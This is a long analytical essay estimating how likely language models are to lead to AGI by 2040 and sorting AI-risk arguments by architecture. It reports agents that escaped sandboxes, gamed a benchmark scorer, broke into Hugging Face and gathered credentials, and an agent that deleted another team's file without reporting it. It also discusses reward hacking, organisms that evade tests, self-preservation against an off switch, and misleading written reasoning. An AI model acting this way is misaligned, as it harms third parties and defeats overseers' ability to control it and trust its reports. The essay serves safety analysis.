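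That guess now looks wrong, since the leading agents of 2026 do reason at length in text. But the reply is an objection only to the idea that planning has to be hidden, so his main claim, that ability and planning arrive together, still stands. Readable plans also make people safer only if the text accurately records the reasoning and somebody reads it in time.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

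In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. One test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were meant to work in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these controls, set up a message board to share discoveries, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products did most of this.

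The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. METR, an AI research institute, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident independently.

The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck went looking for answers elsewhere. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it. Many agents already had the answer they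 needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, so the extra work gained them nothing.

LeCun blames the sandboxes, and told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He is partly right, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and to find an answer, and they pursued that answer very persistently. OpenAI also accepts part of his criticism of the engineering, because it had left out protections that its products have.

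But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says they took dangerous actions "that no human directed" and that were misaligned with their assigned tasks. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they might be exceeding their permission, but continued. Some drifted from their tasks altogether and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. LeCun's description is accurate only if "what they've been asked to do" means getting the answer by any method available.

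Even on LeCun's reading, the incident is not very reassuring. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, holds the opposite view. Hinton fears that AI systems will try to achieve whatever goal people give them, and may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. In July, people set the goal, but the agents themselves arrived at the subgoal of breaking into another company. This is a small and clumsy example of what Hinton describes, and very far from an attempt to get rid of anyone.

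In the incident, the agents kept up a search for days, got past obstacles and chose actions for their expected results. That is agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, so the claim that language models pursue no objectives is very hard to defend for agents like these.

The incident doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. Much of what they did fits the role-player view. One agent hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that giving a model the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. A fixed desire for power would probably not depend so heavily on the setting.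 But an agent that picks up harmful goals from other agents is dangerous even if it started with none.

The incident also tests the idea that readable plans keep people safe. The agents recorded much of what they were doing in plain language, which investigators could read afterwards. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on those tests and nobody was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. Investigators can't tell from the records whether the agents also made plans they didn't write down.

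### How often agents cheat

One incident at one company, in a test that rewards hacking, is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides broader evidence. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

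Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These are all language models, so the higher rates of cheating can't be an unavoidable result of the technology. How developers train and instruct a model probably matters a great deal. Ruthenis claims that the ability to do valuable work and the ability to plot arrive together, which is compatible with a very capable agent that rarely misbehaves. The results do count against a crude version of his argument, in which more capable agents automatically behave worse, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models on the market and cheated least.

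The test measures behavior, and an agent can cheat for several reasons. The one that deleted the file may have learned in training that finishing the task earns reward, or it may have failed to check who was using the file. Neither explanation requires a goal that lasts beyond the task. A low rate of cheating doesn't show that a model has no goals, since an agent that carefully does what its user wants is also pursuing an objective. At a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran a million similar tasks would still see about 8,000 cases of cheating, and an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how bad the worst cases would be.

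## Estimate how likely language models are to lead to AGI

To add up the risk across paths to AGI, we first need the probability that AGI arrives by our chosen date, the end of 2040, and is a language model. We use "language model" in the wide sense, which includes any tools and further training that developers add. If language models help researchers invent a different kind of AI that becomes AGI, we count that probability under the new kind of AI.

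### What the AAAI survey measured

Doubters often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 (AAAI 2025). In it, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

About 20% of the survey's 475 respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical or simulated world). The 76% is therefore probably a share of a smaller group who chose to answer about AGI. They also answered before today's agents existed.

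"Current AI approaches" could mean language models or all of deep learning, so it is unclear which technology the respondents doubted. The Decoder took the narrower reading in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that "just scaling up LLMs" won't produce human-level AI. But Scientific American describes the same survey as asking whether neural networks alone would be enough, which is a much broader question. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is hard to say where a language model that writes programs and sends its proofs to a checker would fall on that scale.

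The word "scaling" can also affect the answer. A researcher who expects AGI to be a language model with some new way of learning after release could answer "very unlikely", because that would take more than scaling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains from the question of whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence, which people tend to merge.

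On the first question, the review cites estimates that language models will use up the good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a new Stanford study that also finds scaling is hitting limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, agrees that parts of the approach seem close to their limits, but says developers could in principle still increase effective computing power by a few more factors of ten. None of this answers the second question, and even if scaling stopped, developers could still change how they train language models.

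Finally, 76% is the share of respondents who doubt that scaling will succeed, not the probability that it will fail. If each of them gave scaling a 20% chance of success and each of the others gave it 70%, the average would be 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 70% = 32%. If the doubters gave it 5% instead, the average would be about 21%. The survey is good evidence that confidence in scaling was a minority view among these researchers in early 2025, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of success near zero.

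### Newer forecasts give dates for AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks for probabilities from experts and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25%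 chance that it happens in 2039 or earlier and a 50% chance that it happens in 2050 or earlier.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These forecasts cover AGI of any kind, so anyone who accepts them can't consistently give language models more than a 20% chance of leading to AGI by that date.

Other informed people expect AGI much sooner. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argued that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly require "business-as-usual research and engineering". In a later note on the essay, Khoja gave a 50% chance that AI will score at least 95 on their AGI scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none seemed especially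 reliable.

With experts this far apart, the track record of specific predictions deserves more weight than a headcount.

### What critics said language models could not do

Mathematics provides the clearest test. In August and September 2025, 277 LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, with Claude's help about fourteen months after the survey.

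The proof refutes only some of the reasons forecasters gave for low numbers. Some pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, and they may turn out to be right about the official dates. Others were wrong to argue that the language-model paradigm fundamentally couldn't do this kind of work, as were several who said it would take "entirely new architectures" and one expert who thought current AI couldn't do such creative mathematics at all. Many of the high forecasters had expected incremental improvements to language models to be enough, especially together with human mathematicians and tools such as Lean, and that is close to what happened.

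Several forecasters also noted that AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier.

Progress on software tasks has been almost as fast. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task would take a human expert. At the start of LEAP's survey in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts didn't expect an even chance of reaching eight hours until 2030. The best agents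 now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they may do so less than 80% of the time.

A third prediction concerned agents in general. One critic wrote in 2025 that language models were terrible at agentic tasks and would not improve rapidly, because no dataset of people doing such tasks compares with the text on the web. The critic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%.

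The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this argument. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The lack of training examples was a much smaller obstacle than the critic thought.

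### What still limits the models

On most of the projects in the same index, however, a client would still have been better off with the human professional. The best score also isn't typical of the field, since Anthropic's table lists only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.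 They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AGI would have to do this sort of work well, so the results are direct evidence against the view that AGI is here or nearly here, though they come from one small organization's tasks.

Vision is another weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. An employee who gets one easy question in seven wrong at least some of the time needs constant checking. However, these rates would overstate the errors in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions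 that some model had got wrong.

Critics' claims about robotics have held up much better. LeCun's complaint that no robot can do a new task without training for it still stands. The chapter on embodied AI in the AAAI report argued that a system can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video, though it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities. Robotics matters less than it seems to when estimating how likely language models are to lead to AGI, because AGI as defined here only has to do intellectual work, such as running a law firm, and not physical tasks, such as folding a shirt. Robotics is relevant if doing intellectual work well turns out to require an understanding of the physical world that a system can only get by acting in it.

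Language models also struggle to learn on the job. A new employee gets better over months, while a language model with frozen weights can build only on its notes. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning among six problems on which it claims language models have made no progress. The others are hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. That claim is no longer believable for planning, since agents now finish day-long tasks, but continual learning is still a serious gap.

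### How Byrnes and LeCun revised their views

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In an interview in early 2026, he said this was never the right word, because it implies that they stop improving in every way. Chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He expects that language models will always be weaker than the human brain in certain ways. He also admitted that he would probably have guessed too low if he'd had to predict what they can do today.

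A claim about "certain axes" could become impossible to refute, since a critic can always find one more thing a model does badly. Byrnes avoids this by naming the axis. He grants that a language model may come up with a new concept, but doubts it could keep building on that concept for months. He suggested that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would be better at using it than Claude Code. Someone could run that test. He was less sure about the economic consequences. He would bet against AI taking over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, but not with great confidence.

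The obvious way around the problem is to retrain the model on what it has learned. A reader suggested to Byrnes that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and the developer could train the next version on it. Byrnes replied that the model would also make mistakes, training would lock them in, and the next version would build on them with more confidence. Another reader thought this would depend on whether the experience included checks against reality, such as experiments and human reviews. If Byrnes is right, the method should work well in mathematics, where a program can catch the mistakes, and badly in fields where nothing catches them. The record so far fits that pattern, but it would look the same if companies had simply worked on mathematics and programming first.

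LeCun has changed his argument less. According to Dina, he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, which builds world models. His argument is still about the physical world, so recent results in mathematics are only weak evidence against it.

### Count failed predictions at the level they tested

The fair way to use this record is to write each prediction down and ask which class of systems it was about.

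| Prediction | What it tests | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't do the creative work that a Millennium Prize problem requires (some LEAP experts, 2025) | Language models with tools | Failed |
| Agents will not improve rapidly at long tasks (a critic, 2025) | Language models with tools | Failed |
| Neural networks need symbolic machinery (Marcus) | Neural networks working alone | Open, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean |
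| Language models can't keep building new concepts on new concepts for months (Byrnes) | Imitative learning with frozen weights | Not clearly tested |
| Language models will not master the physical world (LeCun) | Language models as developers now build them | Standing |

Enthusiasts' predictions should be judged the same way. As Fortune reported in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AGI "could come as early as 2026". With less than a month of 2026 left, no system meets the definition. Amodei's prediction was weak because he said only that AGI "could" come that early, but anyone who thought it very likely to arrive in 2026 should now trust their own reasoning less.

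A failed prediction counts against the argument that produced it, and so against the next prediction from the same argument. A critic may reasonably narrow a claim after it fails, as Byrnes did with "plateau". But a critic who has narrowed a claim three times should be less confident than before.

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change the estimate. Suppose somebody in late 2025 gave a 25% chance that language models would become AGI by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 3. They then see the scores on freelance projects jump, and judge this 2.5 times as likely if language models are on course for AGI as if they are not. The odds become 2.5 to 3, or about 45%. They also see that models still don't learn on the job, despite enormous spending, and judge this only 0.6 times as likely if language models are on course. The odds fall to 1.5 to 3, or 33%. The ratios are judgments,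 but writing them down shows other people exactly where they disagree.

Multiplying in a new ratio for every headline would overstate the evidence. Mathematics and programming both allow automatic checks, so success in one makes success in the other much less surprising, and the two should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Byrnes adds that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized training data and practice environments, and have worked especially hard on programming. Progress there is therefore weaker evidence about fields that nobody has targeted. Results on freelance projects deserve more weight because the projects are more varied and a program can't grade most of them.

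### A defensible range

It helps to estimate the chance of AGI by 2040 and the chance that, if AGI arrives by then, the first one is a language model, then multiply them.

| | AGI by 2040 | Language model, if AGI arrives by then | Language-model AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Confident | 75% | 75% | 56% |

The first column starts from the LEAP experts' 20% by 2039. The low figure is a little above 20% because those experts answered before this autumn's results, some of which came much sooner than they had expected. The high figure is below Khoja's 80% by 2030, even though it allows ten more years, because a model can score high on a scale of abilities without being able to do the work. Epoch's two models, for example, had nearly equal benchmark scores but were 17 points apart on real tasks.

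In the second column, language models have a large advantage if AGI comes soon. Their developers have the money, the engineers and the best results so far, and can add new methods to the models without starting again. A successor would have to be invented and overtake them by 2040. But the rule of thumb that Alexander applied to the transformer gives about a 61% chance of another advance of that size in the fourteen years to 2040 (14/23, since the transformer is nine years old). Such an advance might become part of language models or replace them, and replacement is more likely if learning on the job needs a different kind of training. These reasons support a share between 40% and 75%.

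That gives a range of roughly 10% to 55%, with 30% as a reasonable middle. Someone who goes below 10% needs an argument that covers language models with tools and continued training but would not also have predicted failure on the Riemann hypothesis. Someone well above 55% has to explain why models that do so well on tests still couldn't meet an employer's standard on a single task in November. The estimate should move toward the top of the range or beyond if a model learns an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a good new employee does. It should fall if scores on freelance projects stall near half while companies keep spending heavily on training.

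## Sort the arguments for risk by what they depend on

The middle estimate is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, made up of a 30% chance that it is a language model and a 20% chance that it is something else. How dangerous something else would be depends on which arguments for risk still apply to a system nobody has designed yet. Some arguments apply to any machine that is good at pursuing goals, some only to machines that learn through training, and some only to language models.

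### Arguments about any capable goal-seeker

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI "of any design" will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteract this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot wins no games while it is off, so if it chooses whatever leads to the most wins and understands what its off switch does, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It has a similar reason to take over more computers. Omohundro said he did not care whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the reasoning is the same.

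Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He added that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. The argument for instrumental convergence assumes a goal that extends into the future, because a program that only ever picks the best next move gains nothing from staying in operation.

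In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much this predicts about an agent whose goals we know nothing about, without assuming anything about how the agent is built. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. If one option leaves open every outcome that another does, plus some more, no goal favors the narrower option and some goals favor the wider one. So an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the wider option.

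Most real choices are less clear-cut. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and then gives it one of the other three at random. Option B lets the agent choose one outcome to have a 1/2 chance and leaves each of the others with a 1/6 chance. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers A, because B leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power for every goal, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

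Near-absolute power is the exception, since it would let an agent achieve almost anything it might want. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for systems with a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict little about systems with strong rivals, for which trying to seize power is risky.

Thorstad (2026) challenges the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by separating three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports a forecast of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

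Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most ways of assigning rewards to situations favor keeping options open. An agent that is shut down has no options left, so most reward assignments favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move among but never leave. By the same count, most reward assignments would now favor going to Dreamland. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a real agent will do.

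Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence alone isn't enough to argue for catastrophe. It describes what a capable agent would do if its goals gave too little weight to people, but we still need to explain why its goals would be like that.

One explanation is the gap between a measured target and what people want. Developers can only reward what they can measure, and a measure that tracks the real aim in ordinary conditions often stops tracking it once someone or something tries hard to maximize it. People call this Goodhart's law. A school under pressure to raise test scores may drill its pupils on old tests. Thorstad quotes a more drastic example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumors so that it can run more trials. The argument fails if the measure captures everything that matters,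 if nothing tries very hard to maximize it, or if the system understands what people meant and pursues that.

Competition makes these problems harder to avoid. If a company spends another year on safety tests, a rival may release a similar system first, and an army that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. This argument depends on how companies and governments behave, so it applies to whatever technology they are racing to build. It would fail if the safest systems were also the cheapest and most useful, or if competitors could agree to wait and could check that everyone did.

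### Arguments about trained systems

Other arguments start from the fact that developers choose a reward and some training situations, and get whatever behavior scores well.

Reward hacking is when a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for having as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This is an example of Goodhart's law during training. Reward hacking would stop being a worry if developers could find all the loopholes before they mattered.

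A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun. The reward was correct, because the game gave 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so going right scored just as well as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's usual place, still dodging enemies and obstacles skillfully.

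In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues think this requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and a substitute goal that matches the reward in training but not afterwards. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. A developer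 who doesn't know which substitute goal a system has learned won't know what to vary in training.

The most worrying argument about training concerns learned optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches for good weights, and it might find a network that is itself an optimizer and searches for good plans. The network would then have its own objective, which would have to agree with the training objective only on the training examples. Such a system might even behave well during training so that developers wouldn't change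 it.

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote this, their best example was human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants, but it produced brains that plan for other goals, so people use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues called this an "evocative analogy" and didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

There is now direct evidence for half of the argument. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers to predict where the network would push each box from its internal activity. They saw planned routes form, run into obstacles and change before the network moved, and they could steer the network by altering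 those routes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then found the parts of a similar network that store its plans. Erasing what 37 of those parts carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels the network solved by 41%, while doing the same to 37 other parts cut it by about 10%. The paper found similar mechanisms in four more networks.

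So training can produce a planner that nobody designed, in a network never trained on text. The plans in these experiments served the intended goal of getting the boxes onto the targets, so they are not evidence that learned planners tend to have bad objectives. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the broader claim that a learned optimizer can appear whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including when the model is trained to predict the next word.

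Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a good objection to the analogy with evolution. Evolution could select only genomes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network, so it should control the network's goals much more closely. They think gradient descent resembles learning in a human brain, and point out that children who grow up where everyone thinks charging interest on loans is immoral reliably come to agree.

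This objection also depends on the technology. It is strongest when developers train a network's behavior directly. If they instead chose only a learning rule and a few built-in rewards, and the system then learned for years from its own experience, their position would be more like evolution's. Someone who doubts that deep learning will lead to AGI therefore can't assume that the objection will apply to whatever technology does.

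### Arguments about language models

Human writing is full of lies, threats and revenge, and a model that learns from it can produce all of them. Barnett and colleagues use this to explain why chatbots have made antisemitic remarks and, in tests, resorted to blackmail. They call such behavior distinctly human and see no sign in it of the alien motives that some theorists predict. That may be true, but human motives would still be worrying in a system much more powerful than any person. This argument for risk fails if later training reliably removes the bad behavior.

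Language models also write out their reasoning. If people rely on that reasoning as a safeguard and it leaves out what really led to a decision, they will trust a system they should have stopped. This worry doesn't apply to a system that never reasons in words, but people would then lose the safeguard.

Some of the best reasons for optimism also depend on language models. Thorstad answers Russell's cancer example by putting it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to give everybody tumors and explained why. He argues that a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to misread its instructions so badly. This is fairly convincing evidence that such systems understand instructions, but weaker evidence of how they will behave, since some of OpenAI's agents in July noted that they might be exceeding their permission and carried on. Thorstad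 himself says that assumptions about a system's architecture may matter a great deal. His argument offers no reassurance about a successor that learns little from human text, so a reader who has ruled out language models can't rely on it.

### One failure at every level

Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program so that it passes its tests. The tests are a proxy for whether the program works, and any thorough enough search may find a program that passes them but doesn't work.

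*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with GenProg, software that makes many randomly changed copies of a program, keeps the ones that pass the most tests, and repeats. In one experiment, GenProg had to fix a program that sorted numbers, and the tests checked that its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some stored files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and every other candidate.

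This example involved neither gradient descent nor a language model. A neural network rewarded for passing the same tests could exploit the same loophole, because reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever behavior passed them. A language model would add some knowledge of how human programmers cheat, and perhaps a written record of its plan, but the loophole exists without one.

Another case in the collection is closer to what people fear from advanced AI. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms' copying speed leveled off, then began to rise again. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs that marked the test environment. Ofria changed the inputs, but organisms that sped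 up only some of the time still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking the copying speed of whole family lines.

Selection kept whatever happened to survive the tests, though the organisms didn't know they were being tested and GenProg's programs didn't want high scores. These cases are therefore evidence of a gap between a measure and an aim, but almost no evidence about whether capable agents seek power. We also can't get a failure rate from them, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and picked 32 of the best. In most of these cases, the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it. But they could see that something was wrong by looking at an empty list, and problems are harder to notice when the people checking a system's work can't understand it well.

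### Which doubts remove which arguments

The last two columns of this table assume that the doubt is correct and AGI comes from something else.

| Argument | It fails if | If AGI is not a language model | If AGI does not use deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Capable systems have no long-term goals, or their goals give people enough weight | Stands | Stands |
| Gap between measure and aim | The measure captures everything that matters, or nothing pushes on it hard | Stands | Stands |
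| Competitive pressure | Safe systems cost nothing extra, or rivals agree to wait | Stands | Stands |
| Reward hacking | Developers close every loophole in time | Stands | Keeps the examples from artificial evolution |
| Wrongly generalized goals | Training rules out every substitute goal | Stands | Loses its experiments, but could apply to anything that learns from limited examples |
| Learned optimizers | Training produces no planners, or only planners with the intended goal | Stands | Keeps only the analogy with human evolution |
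| Bad behavior learned from human text | Later training removes it | Goes, unless the successor also learns from such text | Goes, with the same exception |
| Misleading written reasoning | The text is accurate and people read it | Goes, unless the successor also reasons in text | Goes, with the same exception |

Doubt about language models removes only the last two arguments. The experiments with coins, keys and boxes used networks unrelated to language, so they are as relevant to LeCun's world models as to chatbots.

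Doubt about deep learning weakens the arguments for risk more than doubt about language models does, because it leaves most of the arguments about training without their best evidence. The reasoning behind those arguments may still hold. If a robot learned by an entirely new method from a thousand levels with the coin on the right, those levels would still not show whether its builders wanted it to get the coin or to go right.

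Doubts about language models and deep learning don't affect the arguments from instrumental convergence, Goodhart's law or competition. Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in a 2008 talk, before the rise of modern deep learning and nine years before the transformer, so his argument can't depend on the success of either. A critic of deep learning can still lower the estimate of the total risk by showing that no capable goal-seeking system will arrive by 2040.

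### The objection that theory alone deserves little weight

Most of the arguments for risk that don't depend on current technology are theoretical, and Barnett and colleagues think theory of this kind deserves very little weight. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI built with anything like today's methods would have alien goals and kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. Its defenders count bad behavior by chatbots as confirmation but say that friendly behavior proves little. The same reasoning would justify suspecting anyone who behaves well, since a person with bad intentions might act the same way.

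Barnett and colleagues take seriously the risks that have precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). By that standard, someone who expects AGI to come from outside deep learning should be much less confident that it will be dangerous, because few precedents would still apply.

A reader of their essay replied that a logical argument is also evidence. If we can work out that a very capable system would gain by deceiving its trainers, we have a reason to worry even though current systems can't manage it. The reader added that when researchers demonstrate such behavior, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for discounting chatbots' friendliness because developers trained them to sound friendly, so they would sound that way whatever was going on inside them.

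Calling the whole theory unfalsifiable is too strong. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described an imaginary agent that learns to reach red doors but might be seeking red things instead of doors. The coin experiment soon found a failure of this kind. Their paper also suggested that networks might learn to plan without a built-in planner, and the Sokoban studies confirmed it. Barnett himself proposed the game with keys and chests in 2019 to test whether an agent would learn the wrong goal. But these predictions were all about small failures in games. Nobody has tested the step from there to a system that takes control from humanity, which is the step Barnett and colleagues find least believable.

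Losing the evidence from deep learning also doesn't make the risk zero. Suppose somebody thought in 2008, on theory alone, that AGI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and experiments with neural networks later raised their estimate to 15%. If they become convinced that AGI will not use neural networks, they should go back toward 5%. Somebody whose estimate fell from 5% to 1% because chatbots turned out to be helpful should also go back toward 5%.

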